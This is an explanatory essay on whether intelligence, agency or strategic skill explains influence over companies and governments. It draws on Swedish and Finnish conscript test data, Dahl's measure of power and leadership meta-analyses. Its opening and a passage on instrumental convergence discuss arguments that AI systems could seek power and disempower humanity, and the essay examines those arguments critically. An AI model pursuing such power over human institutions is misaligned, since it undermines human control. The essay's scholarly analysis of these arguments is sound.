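# Intelligence, agency and strategic skill as sources of influence over institutions

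## What is being compared, and how it is measured

A minority of people change what companies, courts and governments do. One common explanation is intelligence, meaning that they reason better than others and would score higher on a test of reasoning. Another is drive combined with practical skill in dealing with institutions, such as knowing that one lawsuit may stop a building project when a thousand letters would not. Both explanations can be partly right, so the question is how much each explains.

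The answer also bears on artificial intelligence, because in several accounts of how AI could do great harm, greater intelligence leads to power over human institutions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from the picture that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling the world, and examines an argument that ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects claims about superintelligence, meaning a system far better than humans at nearly every mental task, including the claim that such a system could gain "vast power over the world" merely by sending emails or tweets. Claims like these would gain some support if the most intelligent people tended to run human affairs, but would need another argument if intelligence had little to do with who runs them. Carlsmith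 concedes that comparing species does not settle the matter, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

### The terms

Test-measured intelligence means performance on standardised tests of reasoning, verbal and spatial ability. Psychologists also call it cognitive ability, and IQ is one scale for it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a paper on machine intelligence, reviews the best-known human tests. The Stanford-Binet test covers fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory, while in Raven's progressive matrices test-takers only choose the image that continues a pattern. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common element g, for general intelligence.

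Agency is the tendency to set one's own goals, start acting on them unprompted and persist. A test can measure little of this, because the examiner sets the goal and decides when to start and stop. This omission goes back to the first modern intelligence test, which Alfred Binet devised in 1905. Legg and Hutter quote a definition in which Binet counted initiative and practical sense as part of intelligence, but his test consisted of thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and counting coins.

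Strategic skill is practical skill in choosing targets, timing, allies and the rules or procedures that will affect a decision. An institutional lever is a rule or procedure that lets one party force or block a decision, such as a lawsuit, a ballot measure or a veto. Authority is the formal right to decide, and access is the ability to reach the people who hold that right and be heard by them. Influence is a change in what an institution decides or does that would not have happened without the person or system in question.

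Suppose two engineers at one firm, Karin and Tomas, have identical test scores, and both want the firm to scrap a rule that every purchase above 500 euros needs three managers' signatures. Karin works out in an evening that the rule costs more than it saves, but does nothing about it. Tomas reaches the same conclusion and writes to the whole management team the next morning, during an audit. Nobody answers. He has shown more agency than Karin but little strategic skill. A year later, he waits for the annual review of purchasing rules, finds out that the finance director's own staff lose the most hours to the signatures, and persuades two of them to back his proposal. He then submits it under a clause that requires a vote on any proposal with three backers. That clause is an institutional lever. The finance director has authority, her staff have access to her, and Tomas now has a little access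 through them.

Tomas has had influence if the review drops the rule and would otherwise have kept it. But perhaps the firm was about to install software that made the signatures pointless, and would have dropped the rule anyway. In that case, Tomas got what he wanted without influencing the outcome, and so did Karin, who did nothing. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses a proposal that people like Karin, who get what they want without trying, have luck, and that luck is not power.

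### Two meanings of intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would fit a person, a dog or a computer program, and a test score would not do. After going through some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers they proposed a common core: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this among the definitions that come closest to a consensus. Its mathematical form is

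Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. No program can compute K in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accordingly treats the measure as a theoretical definition that does not suit the direct evaluation of real agents.

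Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and memory, whichever those are, so their formula mentions none of them. They say that an agent with a high score works well over many environments "by definition", and those environments include institutions. An agent that kept failing to influence parliaments and boardrooms would therefore have a lower score, so no record of failures could count against the claim that intelligence brings influence. Strictly, the definition guarantees success only across all environments combined, and the formula gives parliaments very little weight because they are complicated. But most people who use the verbal definition mean success in the actual world, and on that reading "intelligence brings influence" is true whatever happens. That reading also makes Stalin a candidate for the most intelligent person who ever lived, as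 Patel (2026) remarks in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

Definitions of power can make the comparison more circular. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines theorems that aim to prove that AI agents will tend to seek power. Most of these theorems rely on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which treats power as an agent's ability to achieve valuable states in the future. That is almost the same property as intelligence, if intelligence is defined as an ability to achieve goals in many environments.

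The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for catastrophic AI risk mixes two meanings of intelligence, as Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. They think that the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control refers to general intelligence, a collection of cognitive abilities at or above the human level. They think that the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goals refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. Häggström replies that both premises can use the instrumental meaning, since instrumental intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. This makes the argument consistent, but whether a machine that excels at mathematics or programming has all of that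 all-purpose ability, or only part of it, is then an empirical question.

Some defenders of the broad meaning say they do not mean test performance. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes, and they ask readers not to think of "book smarts". Steering can be narrow, as in their example of the chess program Stockfish, which steers a chessboard better than any human but steers nothing else.

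A definition of this kind can still be informative if people measure the ability in one setting and use it to predict success in another. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that talk of an AI's "intelligence advantage" yields no new predictions. Another post there, *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what a weak chess player, who cannot foresee the champion Garry Kasparov's moves, expects to see as a result of believing him highly intelligent. The player can at least expect Kasparov to win, including against opponents Kasparov has never met. This belief is based on some games and predicts the results of others, so it could turn out false. Similarly, a researcher can compare people's scores on a reasoning test taken in youth with what they changed in a ministry or company decades later, and may find that the scores do not predict the changes.

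Carlsmith partly avoids this circularity. By intelligence he means abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and he says in a note that he does not mean "achieving objectives". He treats agentic planning and strategic awareness as separate properties of the systems that worry him. Agentic planning is making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, and strategic awareness is a reasonably accurate grasp of what gaining and maintaining power over humans would bring about. But his definition of advanced capability brings back some of the circularity, because a system has it if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that grant significant power. His examples include political strategy and persuasion.

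### Where the factors overlap

Even when intelligence is measured only by test scores, it is not fully separate from agency and strategic skill. Learning how a planning committee works takes reading, memory and inference, and a person who scores high on reasoning tests will probably learn it faster. Some of what people achieve through strategic skill may therefore be due to intelligence. Whether they use that skill then depends on their agency. Thorstad makes a related point about AI agents, arguing that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would still not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

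The overlap affects how to interpret a statistical comparison. Suppose that people with high scores reach senior posts more often, and that senior posts bring influence. A study that compares only people in equal posts will then find a small effect of intelligence, because it holds fixed the posts through which intelligence led to influence. A study that ignores posts may instead overstate the effect, by attributing to intelligence advantages that came from a wealthy family which also paid for good schools. The contributions of different traits also may not add up. If a change requires both a sound plan and someone to carry it through, Karin's analysis produces nothing without Tomas's persistence, so no percentage split between the two describes the result.

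### Measures of influence

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), begins with a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, and nobody would say that he has power over them. A policeman who sends traffic left or right when it would ordinarily go straight on does have power. Dahl, a political scientist, concludes that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He uses "power" and "influence" interchangeably here, and he puts a number on both:

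M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a given way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not act. A student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays; if Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.98. If a televised appeal by the President raises the chance that the Senate votes for a tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4, M is 0.3. M can also fall below zero. Dahl imagines a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn, and a persistent campaigner may have the same effect on a legislature. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, which compares Dahl's formula with its rivals, describes another approach that makes the ability to restrict the range of outcomes the essence of influence. On either approach one has to know what would have happened otherwise.

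Researchers can rarely observe influence directly, so most studies record something easier to observe. Many record position, meaning whether a person became a chief executive, a legislator or a minister. Dahl treats position as part of the *base* of power, the resources that someone could exploit, which is inert until its holder uses it. He gives the example of the XYZ Corporation, whose president announces new policies and immediately gets the top officials to comply. Every one of those policies turns out to have come from the head of the sales department, so anyone judging influence by job title would wrongly credit the president.

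Tax records show pay for whole populations, but a highly paid surgeon may change no institution, while a campaigner on a small salary may change a law. Where schools, universities and employers select on exams, both pay and position can also overstate the influence of people with high test scores, who will earn more and hold better posts even if they have no greater effect on what their organisations decide. Ratings by colleagues or superiors can pick up informal influence that official records don't show, but raters may mistake confidence or talkativeness for influence, or infer influence from a person's rank.

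The only direct measure of influence is how many decisions a person changed. To count them, a researcher needs a comparison: an experiment that randomly assigns who makes an appeal, a set of similar decisions in which the person took no part, or at least a dated record of who proposed what first. Even good measurements do not always produce a single ranking. Dahl gives the example that he can get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police can keep about half the people who park near his office from overstaying the limit. He sees no valid way to say which of them has more power, because the responses differ in kind as well as in number.

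### Reading scores and correlations

Studies report test scores on several scales. The standard deviation, or SD, is the usual unit of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average. IQ scales have an average of 100, and one SD is usually 15 points. A percentile gives the share of people who score lower, so an IQ of 115 is at about the 84th percentile and an IQ of 130 is at about the 98th. The Swedish military scores its conscripts in stanines, which are steps on a nine-step scale with an average of 5. Each step is half an SD wide, except the top and bottom steps, which include everyone further from the average. The table gives the upper half of the scale, and the lower half mirrors it.

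| Stanine | Distance from the mean, in SD | IQ equivalent | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 96 to 104 | 40 to 60 |
| 6 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 104 to 111 | 60 to 77 |
| 7 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 111 to 119 | 77 to 89 |
| 8 | 1.25 to 1.75 | 119 to 126 | 89 to 96 |
| 9 | above 1.75 | above 126 | above 96 |

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. Its square is the variance explained, the share of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of .27 between intelligence and some outcome explains about 7% of the variance, and the other 93% reflects other causes, chance and measurement error. The 7% figure may understate how much the relation matters in practice. With r at .27, people one standard deviation above average in intelligence will be,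 on average, .27 standard deviations above average on the outcome. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will also be higher on the outcome about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the measures were unrelated. None of these figures shows that intelligence caused the difference.

A correlation also weakens when a study covers only people who were already selected on the trait, an effect called range restriction. If a firm promotes only high scorers, for example, a researcher will find few low-scoring executives there to compare them with. Suppose test scores correlate at .50 with some outcome in the whole population. In a group whose scores spread only half as widely, the correlation would be about .28, and the share of variance explained would drop from 25% to 8%, even though each extra point on the test would make as much difference to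 the outcome as before. Researchers who know the spread in the full population can correct for this if they assume that the relation is linear and that people were selected on test scores alone.

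## Test scores of chief executives, politicians and top earners

Sweden and Finland have unusually complete records for comparing people's test scores with the posts they later reach. For decades, both countries called up nearly all young men for military service at about 18 to 20, tested their reasoning and assessed their personality. Both also keep registers of residents' jobs, pay and education, and lists of everyone who stands for public office. Researchers can link these records to compare the scores of men who went on to run companies or sit in parliament with those of other men, all tested before their careers began. Because the tests covered nearly all men, range restriction is much less of a problem than in a study of executives alone.

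### What the two armies measured

The Swedish examination took two days. A written test covered inductive reasoning, synonyms, spatial ability and technical comprehension, and the army combined the four results into one stanine, a standardized score from 1 to 9. Conscripts had a reason to try because better results led to more rewarding placements.

A psychologist also interviewed the conscripts and gave them a second stanine, which serves as the Swedish measure of non-cognitive ability. According to *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), a conscript scored higher if he was willing to take responsibility, was independent and outgoing, and showed persistence, emotional stability and initiative. A strong wish to serve in the army did not raise his score and could even lower it. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) lists more detailed criteria,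 such as whether the conscript started things without outside pressure, carried out his plans and stayed focused.

Those three items come close to agency. But the interview also gave credit for having friends, tolerating stress and not being anxious, so a calm and popular conscript with few plans of his own could score well. Adams and her co-authors had only the total score, so they could not separate the three items from the rest.

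Dal Bó and his co-authors use a closely related leadership score. The army gave it only to men who scored 5 or higher on the cognitive test. Before the interview, the psychologist saw the conscript's test result and school grades, so the leadership score may partly reflect the psychologist's respect for a good test result. The leadership and cognitive scores correlate at .34, so they are far from interchangeable.

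Finland used a questionnaire instead of an interview. Its 218 questions give separate scores for eight traits, as described in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025). Three of the traits relate to agency. Leadership motivation is a preference for taking charge and influencing others, activity-energy is a tendency to work fast and vigorously, and achievement striving includes a readiness to make sacrifices for success. The other five are self-confidence, deliberation, sociability, dutifulness and how traditionally masculine a man's interests are. Separate scores let researchers see which trait matters, which the Swedish total does not allow. But the young men described themselves, and since the army used the answers in choosing future officers, some may have slanted their answers. The Finnish cognitive test has 40 verbal,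 40 arithmetic and 40 visuospatial questions, and the visuospatial part resembles Raven's matrices.

Neither army measured strategic skill. An interview with an 18-year-old cannot show whether he would know which committee to approach, or when. The records also contain almost no information about women. As a substitute, Dal Bó and his co-authors measure how much people earn compared with others of the same age, education, sector and municipality. By that measure, women in Swedish politics stand out from the population at least as much as the men do, but earnings are a poor substitute for a reasoning test.

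### Chief executives

Adams and her co-authors linked the test scores of 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978 to the companies register. About 26,000 of them headed a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Most of the companies were small, and only 148 of the men ran a large one, with assets above 10 billion kronor (about 1.3 billion dollars).

The median chief executive of a large firm scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He scored higher than 92% of men in the interview, which measured non-cognitive ability, and was taller than 74% of them. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% in cognitive ability. They averaged about 1.0 SD above the mean on the cognitive test, the same as engineers and less than doctors, who averaged 1.2. They differed from other demanding professions mainly in non-cognitive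 ability, averaging 1.3 SD above the mean, compared with 0.7 for doctors and 0.5 for engineers.

The interview rating of non-cognitive ability was also the best predictor of who became a chief executive. In a typical year, 1.1% of the men in the data held such a post. Among men equal on the other two traits, that share was 0.59 percentage points higher with one extra SD of non-cognitive ability, 0.31 points higher with one of cognitive ability and 0.12 points higher with one of height. Adams and colleagues convert these figures into weights of 58% for non-cognitive ability, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. They calculate that a centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Being tall hardly helps anyone run a company, so the traits may partly predict who impresses the people who appoint executives, or who had a healthy and prosperous childhood.

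These weights mostly describe small companies, because most of the chief executives ran one. Among the men who had become chief executives, cognitive and non-cognitive ability predicted the size of the firm about equally well. Cognitive ability predicted pay slightly better, with one SD associated with about 13% more pay, compared with 11% for non-cognitive ability. The advantage of non-cognitive over cognitive ability was therefore largest in predicting who became a chief executive.

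When the three traits are combined with these weights, the median large-firm chief executive ranks in the top 5% of men, but more than 60,000 men in the data had a better combination. About 18,000 of them worked in corporate management, more than 100 for every chief executive of a large firm, and 3,610 of those were running smaller companies. Some were still young, since the youngest men in the data turned 32 in 2010, and others may not have wanted to run a large firm. Adams and her co-authors doubt that preferences explain much of the gap, because that would require a large share of these managers to dislike the idea of a top post. They suggest that relevant experience, early connections and luck, such as landing a valuable internship, may help explain it, but they measured none of these.

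Low scores hindered men much more reliably than high scores helped them. None of the 148 executives scored in the bottom three stanines on either test, although about a fifth of all men did. Adams and her co-authors therefore describe the traits as apparently necessary but not sufficient.

Founders are especially relevant to influence because nobody appoints them and their organisations would often not exist without them. Founders of family firms averaged only about 0.3 SD above the population in cognitive ability and 0.5 SD above it in non-cognitive ability. Compared with hired executives of non-family firms of the same size, they scored 0.23 SD lower in cognitive ability but only 0.12 SD lower in non-cognitive ability. The category is rough because it includes every family-managed firm not run by a later generation. Still, if intelligence were the main requirement for building a company,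 we would not expect founders to score lower than hired executives.

### Politicians and other professions

Sweden's municipalities run schools, child care and elderly care, and spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. Most councillors are part-time and keep their ordinary jobs, while the mayor works full time. Dal Bó and colleagues compared these politicians and members of the national parliament with other elite groups. The table gives the average stanines in 2011 for men born between 1951 and 1980. The IQ column shows the cognitive averages converted to IQ using the population mean of 5.1 and SD of 1.9.

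| Group | Cognitive score | Approximate IQ | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who did not win a seat | 5.5 | 103 | 5.5 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 106 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 110 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 106 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 113 | 6.8 |
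| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 113 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 113 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 115 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 118 | 6.5 |

The groups in the table with formal power over institutions all scored above average, but not far above it. Mayors had the same average cognitive and leadership scores as chief executives of medium-sized firms. Doctors and academics outscored both groups on the cognitive test, but academics had some of the lowest leadership scores in the table. These comparisons do not show that intelligence is of little use to a politician, because many able people prefer medicine to politics. How much a score helped someone get a political post also depends on how few such posts there are.

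Mayors scored 6.4 on leadership and 6.2 on the cognitive test, but the average man also scored slightly higher on leadership, at 5.3 compared with 5.1. In figures that pool six elections from 1991 to 2010, mayors were about 0.7 SD above the population on both measures. The leadership figure probably understates their lead, because it compares them only with men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test, and such men tend to be better at leadership too.

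Average scores rise from candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament, and Dal Bó and his co-authors conclude that ability rises steadily with political power. Their own description of Swedish politics makes the last step, from mayor to member of parliament, doubtful. They write that people commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, and they cite politicians who turned down a seat in parliament to stay mayor. Yet members of parliament score higher than mayors on both tests, so the difference, though only about a tenth of an SD, runs opposite to perceived influence.

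Comparing brothers is one way to check whether a wealthy family produces both a high score and a political career. Politicians scored higher than their brothers. On the cognitive test, this gap was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, and on leadership it was 78% as large. Most of the politicians' advantage therefore cannot come from the family they grew up in. The fathers of councillors also had incomes spread almost evenly over the range, whereas the fathers of doctors and of executives in large companies were much more often rich. Family background is therefore a bigger concern in the evidence on executives, but it does not fully account for the relation between scores and pay. When Adams and her co-authors compared brothers with the same level and field of education, one SD higher cognitive ability still went with about 7% more pay, and one SD higher non-cognitive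 ability with about 8% more.

In Sweden, parties largely choose who fills the seats they win. They rank their candidates on a list, tend to place men with higher test scores nearer the top, and fill seats largely in that order. Dal Bó and his co-authors suggest that party members notice ability when they watch each other argue and make proposals. Candidates pay almost nothing to run because parties receive public money for their campaigns. Where candidates have to raise their own money, wealth and connections may matter more and test scores less.

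Finland leaves more of the choice to voters, who pick one candidate by number rather than accept a party's ranking. Jokela and his co-authors studied municipal elections there from 1996 to 2017, along with a sample of national candidates and members of parliament. Losing candidates scored higher on average than the male population on all three parts of the cognitive test and on seven personality traits, and winners scored higher still. Local politicians scored about as well as men with a university degree or a high-skill job. Members of parliament scored slightly higher than local politicians in cognitive ability and considerably higher in non-cognitive ability. Finnish voters may have known more about their candidates than voting by number suggests, because about half of the respondents in one survey personally knew the candidate they had voted for.

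In the separate Finnish trait scores, leadership motivation and dutifulness were the strongest personality predictors of standing for office, with the other traits held equal. A man who said at about 19 that he liked to take charge was more likely to stand years later, as one would expect of someone with more agency. Dutifulness covers honesty and respect for social norms, such as whether a man would return the money if a shop gave him too much change. Among those who stood, dutifulness and activity-energy were particularly important for winning.

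Of the three cognitive scores, arithmetic best predicted both standing for election and winning, followed by verbal ability. Among men whose other scores were equal, those who did better in visuospatial reasoning, the part most like a classic IQ test, were less likely to stand and less likely to win. This does not mean that reasoning ability harms a political career, because people who reason well usually also do well in arithmetic and language.

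### The dispute over the highest earners

The registers also record everyone's pay, so researchers can check whether the highest earners have exceptional scores, but they disagree about the answer. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used the test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability rose strongly with wages overall, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at about one SD above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Ability also levelled off with rising occupational prestige, but the plateau was weaker.

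The researchers had expected a result like this. They think social background and accumulating advantages matter more than ability at the top, where an early success brings opportunities for the next. The University of Amsterdam (2023) also gave luck as a probable explanation. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as seeing no evidence that people with extraordinary wages are "more deserving than those who earn only half those wages." The cognitive test alone cannot support that conclusion, because someone could deserve high pay for persistence, judgement or skill with people, which the researchers did not study.

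In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, the economist Marko Terviö (2023) drew the same curve for Finland, using men's average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, the same ages as in the Swedish study. Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries look almost identical, with average ability flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and rising after that. In the top tenth, the Swedish curve flattens, while the Finnish one becomes steeper. Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average cognitive score at about the 60th percentile, those at the 90th averaged the 68th, and those in the top 1% averaged the 80th. Non-cognitive ability followed nearly the same curve.

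The Finnish data have two weaknesses, but neither seems to explain the steeper curve. Statistics Finland replaces wages in the top 1% with a single typical value, so Terviö could not rank people reliably within that group. If anything, this should flatten the curve. The army has scores for only 80% of men, compared with 94% in the Swedish data. But coverage in Finland is about the same throughout the upper half of earners, so the few missing men in the top tenth would have to be very unusual to reverse the result. Terviö suggests that the countries may separate wages from capital income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden did not take the test seriously. He finds neither explanation conclusive and calls the difference a mystery.

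Swedish chief executives do not fit the plateau well either. Adams and colleagues report that average cognitive scores rise from 6.0 for heads of small firms to 7.2 for heads of large ones, while average income rises from about 750,000 to 6.2 million kronor. Fortune puts the start of the plateau at about 600,000 kronor, so all these average incomes are above it. Adams and her co-authors also split the top cognitive stanine into four groups, each about 1% of the population, to test whether very high intelligence might handicap an executive, and found that pay still rose roughly in line with scores.

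Both Swedish results could be correct if different jobs dominate different parts of the pay scale. Adams and her co-authors found that doctors averaged 7.5 on the cognitive test and earned 834,000 kronor, while finance professionals averaged 6.3 and earned 1,071,000. Doctors and engineers may be more common among high earners, and bankers and executives among very high earners. The average score could then stop rising with income, even though better-paid executives score higher than other executives. This conjecture would explain the difference from Finland only if the highest-paid Finns had a different mix of jobs from the highest-paid Swedes.

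The dispute is also only about whether average scores keep rising with pay among people who already earn a lot. Even if they plateau, a higher score could still help people earn more. If an exam decided who entered the well-paid professions and chance decided pay within them, average scores would be flat among the well paid, yet a better exam result would still raise anyone's expected income. Terviö also checked how earnings varied with ability in Finland, and found that average earnings rose with ability all the way up.

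Even in the Finnish data, only 29% of the top 1% of earners were in the highest cognitive stanine, roughly the top 4% of men, so most did not have exceptional scores. The curve would be weak evidence about influence even if it were settled, because pay is an imperfect measure of influence. Swedish mayors earned about two-thirds as much as executives with the same average scores, though a mayor's decisions affect every school in the municipality. Linköping University (2023) reports that cognitive ability also does not explain why some high-status occupations have more prestige than others, in a group that includes judges, members of parliament, doctors and accountants.

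### Effects on what institutions did

Most of this evidence is about who reached a given post or salary. Two of the studies also looked for effects on what organisations did afterwards.

Adams and her co-authors followed nearly 1,700 executives who had worked in at least two firms. If a company borrows more under a particular executive, and that executive's next company does too, the habit probably belongs to the executive. The researchers estimated these personal effects on investment, acquisitions, debt, cash holdings, dividends and operating returns. The executives differed in these effects, but their test scores and height, three traits in all, together with the year in which a man took the test, accounted for only 1.5% to 3.1% of the differences.

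Of 18 relations between a trait and an outcome, three were statistically significant at the usual threshold, when chance alone would produce about one. All three involved cognitive ability. Executives with higher scores ran firms with more debt, more acquisitions and slightly lower operating returns. Adams and her co-authors suggest that struggling firms may look for abler executives, which would explain the lower returns even if intelligence does no harm. A few years at two firms also give only a rough estimate of an executive's style, which makes every trait look less important. Companies may also hire someone to carry out a change they have already decided to make. These results therefore give little support to the idea that intelligence strongly affects how executives run firms, but they cannot rule out an effect.

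The Finnish researchers had a better comparison, because luck decides some council seats. Each party receives seats in proportion to its votes and gives them to its candidates with the most personal votes, so a few votes can decide who gets the last seat. When two candidates of the same party nearly tie, the winner is close to random, and the balance between the parties is the same either way. Jokela and colleagues used these close results to compare councils that happened to gain members with a certain trait against councils that happened to miss out on them, which comes near to measuring influence in Dahl's sense.

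Councils that gained more members with high leadership motivation had healthier municipal finances afterwards. This indicates that electing these men, instead of others from the same party, changed what their municipalities did with money. Leadership motivation itself may not be the cause, since men who like to take charge may also be more energetic or more experienced than the party colleagues they narrowly beat. Members with higher cognitive ability seemed to have a similar effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero or to show that intelligence mattered less than leadership motivation.

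## Studies of leadership and careers: intelligence, personality and political skill

The Swedish and Finnish registers contain little about how well people did once they had reached a post, and nothing about strategic skill. Organisational psychologists have studied both in hundreds of smaller studies. In a typical study, managers complete a test or questionnaire and are rated by the people around them. Results from small samples vary a lot, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses, which average the correlations from many samples. They usually raise the average somewhat to correct for imprecise measurement, and sometimes again to correct for range restriction.

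### Tested and perceived intelligence

*Intelligence and leadership* (2004), by the psychologist Timothy Judge and two colleagues, combines results from 151 samples. The average correlation between intelligence and leadership was .21, or .27 after correction for range restriction, so intelligence explained about 4% to 7% of the differences in leadership between people. Leadership included both coming to be seen as a leader and leading well. The researchers concluded that the relation is considerably weaker than psychologists had thought.

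Whether a study measured leadership objectively or through other people's perceptions made no difference to the correlation, but ratings of how intelligent someone seemed correlated more strongly with leadership than written test scores did. If the ratings were just rough guesses at test scores, they should predict leadership less well than the scores themselves. Suppose that test scores correlate .20 with leadership and that colleagues' impressions correlate .50 with test scores. If the impressions were related to leadership only through the ability that the test measures, they would correlate .50 × .20 = .10 with leadership, half as much as the test. Since the ratings actually correlate more strongly than the tests do, they must also reflect something other than the ability that the tests measure.

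One explanation is implicit leadership theory, which holds that people expect leaders to be intelligent, among other things, and accept as leaders those who fit their expectations. A manager who speaks fluently and never hesitates could then gain followers by seeming clever, without reasoning any better than a quieter colleague. The 2004 review treats its results as support for the theory. But people may also assume that whoever runs the department must be clever, or rate someone they like highly on everything. Their impressions may also reflect real abilities that a written test misses, such as good judgement in meetings.

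The review also found support for cognitive resource theory, which predicts that intelligence helps most when leaders are calm enough to think and when they tell the group what to do. Under this theory, a good plan has no effect if the leader keeps it private. The finding suggests that intelligence matters more than the average of .21 indicates in some situations and hardly matters in others.

### The falling estimate for job performance

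The difference between .21 and .27 comes from the correction for range restriction, and psychologists disagree about when that correction is justified. Their dispute is mainly about job performance in general, where the estimates have fallen much further. For years the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence and job performance was .51, published by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter in 1998. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined earlier meta-analyses of twentieth-century data and arrived at .31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation was .16 before corrections and .22 after.

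The estimated share of variance explained has dropped from 26% to 10% and then to 5%. The strength of the relation also differs between settings. In the 2023 analysis, the average correlation is .22 with a standard deviation of .11, so if the true correlations follow a bell curve, about four-fifths of them lie between .08 and .36.

The first drop came from a technical change in how researchers correct for range restriction, the narrowing of the spread of scores when a firm hires only some applicants. In a predictive study, a firm tests its applicants, hires some of them and measures their performance later, so researchers can see how much hiring narrowed the spread. In a concurrent study, people who already work at the firm take the test, and researchers often do not know how the firm chose them. Earlier meta-analyses corrected both kinds of study, and Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023)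 describe flaws in those corrections in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. For example, if a firm hired its staff by interview, and interview results have little to do with test scores, the scores of staff will be spread almost as widely as those of applicants, so there is little to correct.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice not to correct concurrent studies for range restriction, pointing to settings where it would be substantial. Other critics consider the revision premature and too dependent on subjective decisions. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues reply that they favour correction whenever researchers have the necessary information about applicants. When that information is missing, they expect range restriction to be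 small in many settings, so an uncorrected estimate would be only modestly too low.

A standard formula shows how much range restriction it would take to restore the older figures:

r_c = U · r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, r_c is the correlation among applicants, and U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. Raising the correlation from .22 to .31 requires a U of about 1.4, which a selective employer might produce. Raising it to .51 requires a U of about 2.6. Correcting for range restriction alone is therefore unlikely to restore the .51, especially as the .22 already includes a correction for the predictive studies.

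The estimated correlations between intelligence and leadership are about as large as the new estimate for job performance. If intelligence were unusually important for leading people, we would expect them to be clearly higher.

### Personality and behaviour

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits. Extraverts are outgoing and assertive, conscientious people are dependable and work hard towards goals, and open people are curious about new ideas. Emotional stability means staying calm under pressure, and agreeableness means being considerate and cooperative. Assertiveness and striving for achievement are close to parts of agency, though none of the five traits is the same as agency.

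Two years before the review of intelligence, Judge and other colleagues averaged 222 correlations between these traits and leadership in *Personality and leadership* (2002). Extraversion had the strongest relation, at .31, followed by conscientiousness at .28, both higher than the .21 for intelligence. In *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership*, DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) analysed intelligence and personality together with leaders' behaviour. The table gives the averages from Judge's two reviews for leadership in general and for effectiveness alone, and DeRue and his co-authors' results for the performance of the leader's group.

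| Trait | Leadership in general | Leader's effectiveness | Group's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .21 | .15 | .04 |
| Extraversion | .31 | .24 | .00 |
| Conscientiousness | .28 | .16 | .31 |
| Openness | .24 | .24 | .13 |
| Emotional stability | .24 | .22 | −.03 |
| Agreeableness | .08 | .21 | .20 |

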